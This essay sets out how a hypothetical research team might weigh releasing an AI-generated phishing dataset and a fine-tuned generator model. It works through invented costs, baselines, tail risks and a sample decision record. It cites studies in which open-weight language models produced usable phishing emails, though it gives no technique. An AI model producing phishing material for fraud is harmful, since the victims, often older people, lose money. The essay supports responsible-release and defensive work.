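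The rise in successful messages depends on what criminals can already use. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on requests for phishing material. Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was one of them, and 45.5 percent of the phishing emails it wrote were ready to use. This supports the assumption that a comparable model is available, although an email can be ready to use without being very persuasive.

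*PEEK* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An analyser based on ChatGPT classified 21.4 percent of the emails from the original Llama model as realistic phishing, compared with about 81 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.8 percent with Chen and colleagues' method. Their generator raises this share by 63 percentage points for a beginner who can only use the original model, but by about 4 points for someone who can fine-tune it. The invented team should run the same comparison on its own model, along with filter tests and a trial with consenting volunteers.

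The benefit also has to be measured against what defenders could already do with existing data. One of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested was right 54 percent of the time before they trained it on their messages and 91 percent afterwards. Training it on an older collection of machine-written phishing emails instead brought it to 83 percent, so their messages improved on the older collection by 8 points, not 37.

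Defenders also have other sources of data. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) provides an open dataset of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) used 3.8 million phishing emails from an industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group. If such alternatives reduce the benefit of fully releasing the invented dataset to $10,000, full release does $10,000 of net harm even in the first case. A few email providers could estimate the benefit by training their filters with and without the new messages and comparing how much fraud they catch.

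The assumption that the dataset accounts for only a quarter of the harm is also doubtful, since a criminal could use the messages to train another generator. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 11,000 emails, which a small group could also do. In the first case, if the dataset accounts for more than half of the harm, full release is better than releasing the dataset without the checkpoint, because withholding the checkpoint prevents too little harm to justify the lost benefit. The team could ask a colleague to rebuild the model from the dataset alone and record the cost and the quality of the result.

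### What the sum leaves out

The formula gives equal weight to a dollar stolen from a pensioner and a dollar saved by an email company. In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over made 25 percent of phishing complaints but suffered 36 percent of the losses, about $77 million. The team could give victims' losses more weight. If it counted each stolen dollar as four dollars, the gated dataset would come out slightly ahead of the open one in the first case.

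Some people would reject this kind of weighing altogether. Teaching material from the University of Edinburgh describes another approach to research ethics, in which researchers avoid violating individuals' rights. On that view, the team would have to remove a real victim's name from the messages even if leaving it in made the filter slightly better.

Rare large losses are also hard to see in an average. An average of $2,000 could mean that most victims lost $1,127 and about one in 140 lost $123,005. With 10 extra victims a year, the harm would be about $11,000 in most years, but in roughly one year in 14 it would exceed $130,000. Low losses in the first year are therefore weak evidence that the release was safe. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. Here, the chance that it exceeds $100,000 in a year is about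 7 percent.

The table also leaves out that the team can open a gated dataset later but can't close an open one. Suppose the team considers the two cases equally likely and will know in three months which is true. Opening the dataset immediately has an expected net benefit of $62,500 in the first year. Gating it for three months, then opening it only if a comparable model is available, raises the expected net benefit to about $69,700.

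Harm to public debate has no agreed dollar value. A model that imitates a bank can probably also imitate a worried voter writing to a member of parliament, and leaving such letters out of the calculation in effect values their harm at zero. The team can still work out how large that harm would have to be to change the decision. In the first case, the open dataset comes out ahead of the gated one by only $6,500 a year, so even a small harm to public debate could change the decision.

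### The record to publish

A short written record lets others check the decision and the team revisit it when the facts change. It would also fit in a conference paper's ethics appendix. All the entries below are invented, and the expected values assume the two cases are equally likely.

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Share the dataset with approved applicants. Keep the checkpoint private. |
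| Options compared | Expected yearly net benefit: gated dataset $67,250; open dataset $62,500; nothing $0; full release −$10,000. |
| Baselines | Three open-weight models, fine-tuned in the same way, and two public phishing datasets. Tests will finish in three months. |
| Weakest estimates | Misusers: 10 to 250. Average loss: $1,100 to $123,000. |
| Remaining harm | A recipient could leak the messages, and a criminal could train a new generator on them. |
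| Harm without a price | Fake letters to politicians and newspapers. |
| Outside reviewers | A fraud investigator and an email provider's engineer. The investigator preferred to release nothing, because older customers would bear much of the loss. |
| What would change the decision | If a comparable model is available, open the dataset. If a copy leaks or a cheap rebuild works well, stop approving applicants and warn email providers. |
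| Next review | In three months, or sooner if the data, the model or the form of release changes. |

The last entry follows Tse and colleagues, who advise developers to retest the affected parts after any such change instead of relying on an earlier assessment. Before doing the sums, the team should also set a limit on the total harm it will accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends a stable limit of this kind to control a series of small increases.

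### Signs of a bad decision

It is a bad sign if the record compares full release only with releasing nothing, since the team may never have considered publishing the dataset alone. A single exact figure with no range is also a bad sign, especially if nobody on the team can say which estimate would change the answer.

Inconsistent baselines are harder to spot. A team that wants to publish may compare the harm with the best available alternative but the benefit with having nothing at all. This makes the harm look small and the benefit look large. With the figures in *PEEK*, the team would be weighing a 4-point improvement for criminals against a 37-point improvement for defenders. If both were compared with the best available alternative, the improvements would be 4 points for criminals and 8 for defenders.

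If the team announced the release in March and estimated the harm in April, it probably chose the numbers to fit the decision. Reviewers should also worry if readers could easily rebuild the withheld part from the published one, or if everyone who approved the release is an author of the paper.

Refusing to publish can be just as careless. If a team keeps its dataset private because phishing is dangerous, without asking any filter developers whether the messages would help, it may give up $90,000 a year in benefits to prevent $5,000 of harm.

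A scam that uses the dataset doesn't by itself prove the team decided badly, because the team expected some harm and judged the benefit to be larger. The team would be much more at fault if a reviewer had predicted that scam and nobody had answered the warning.
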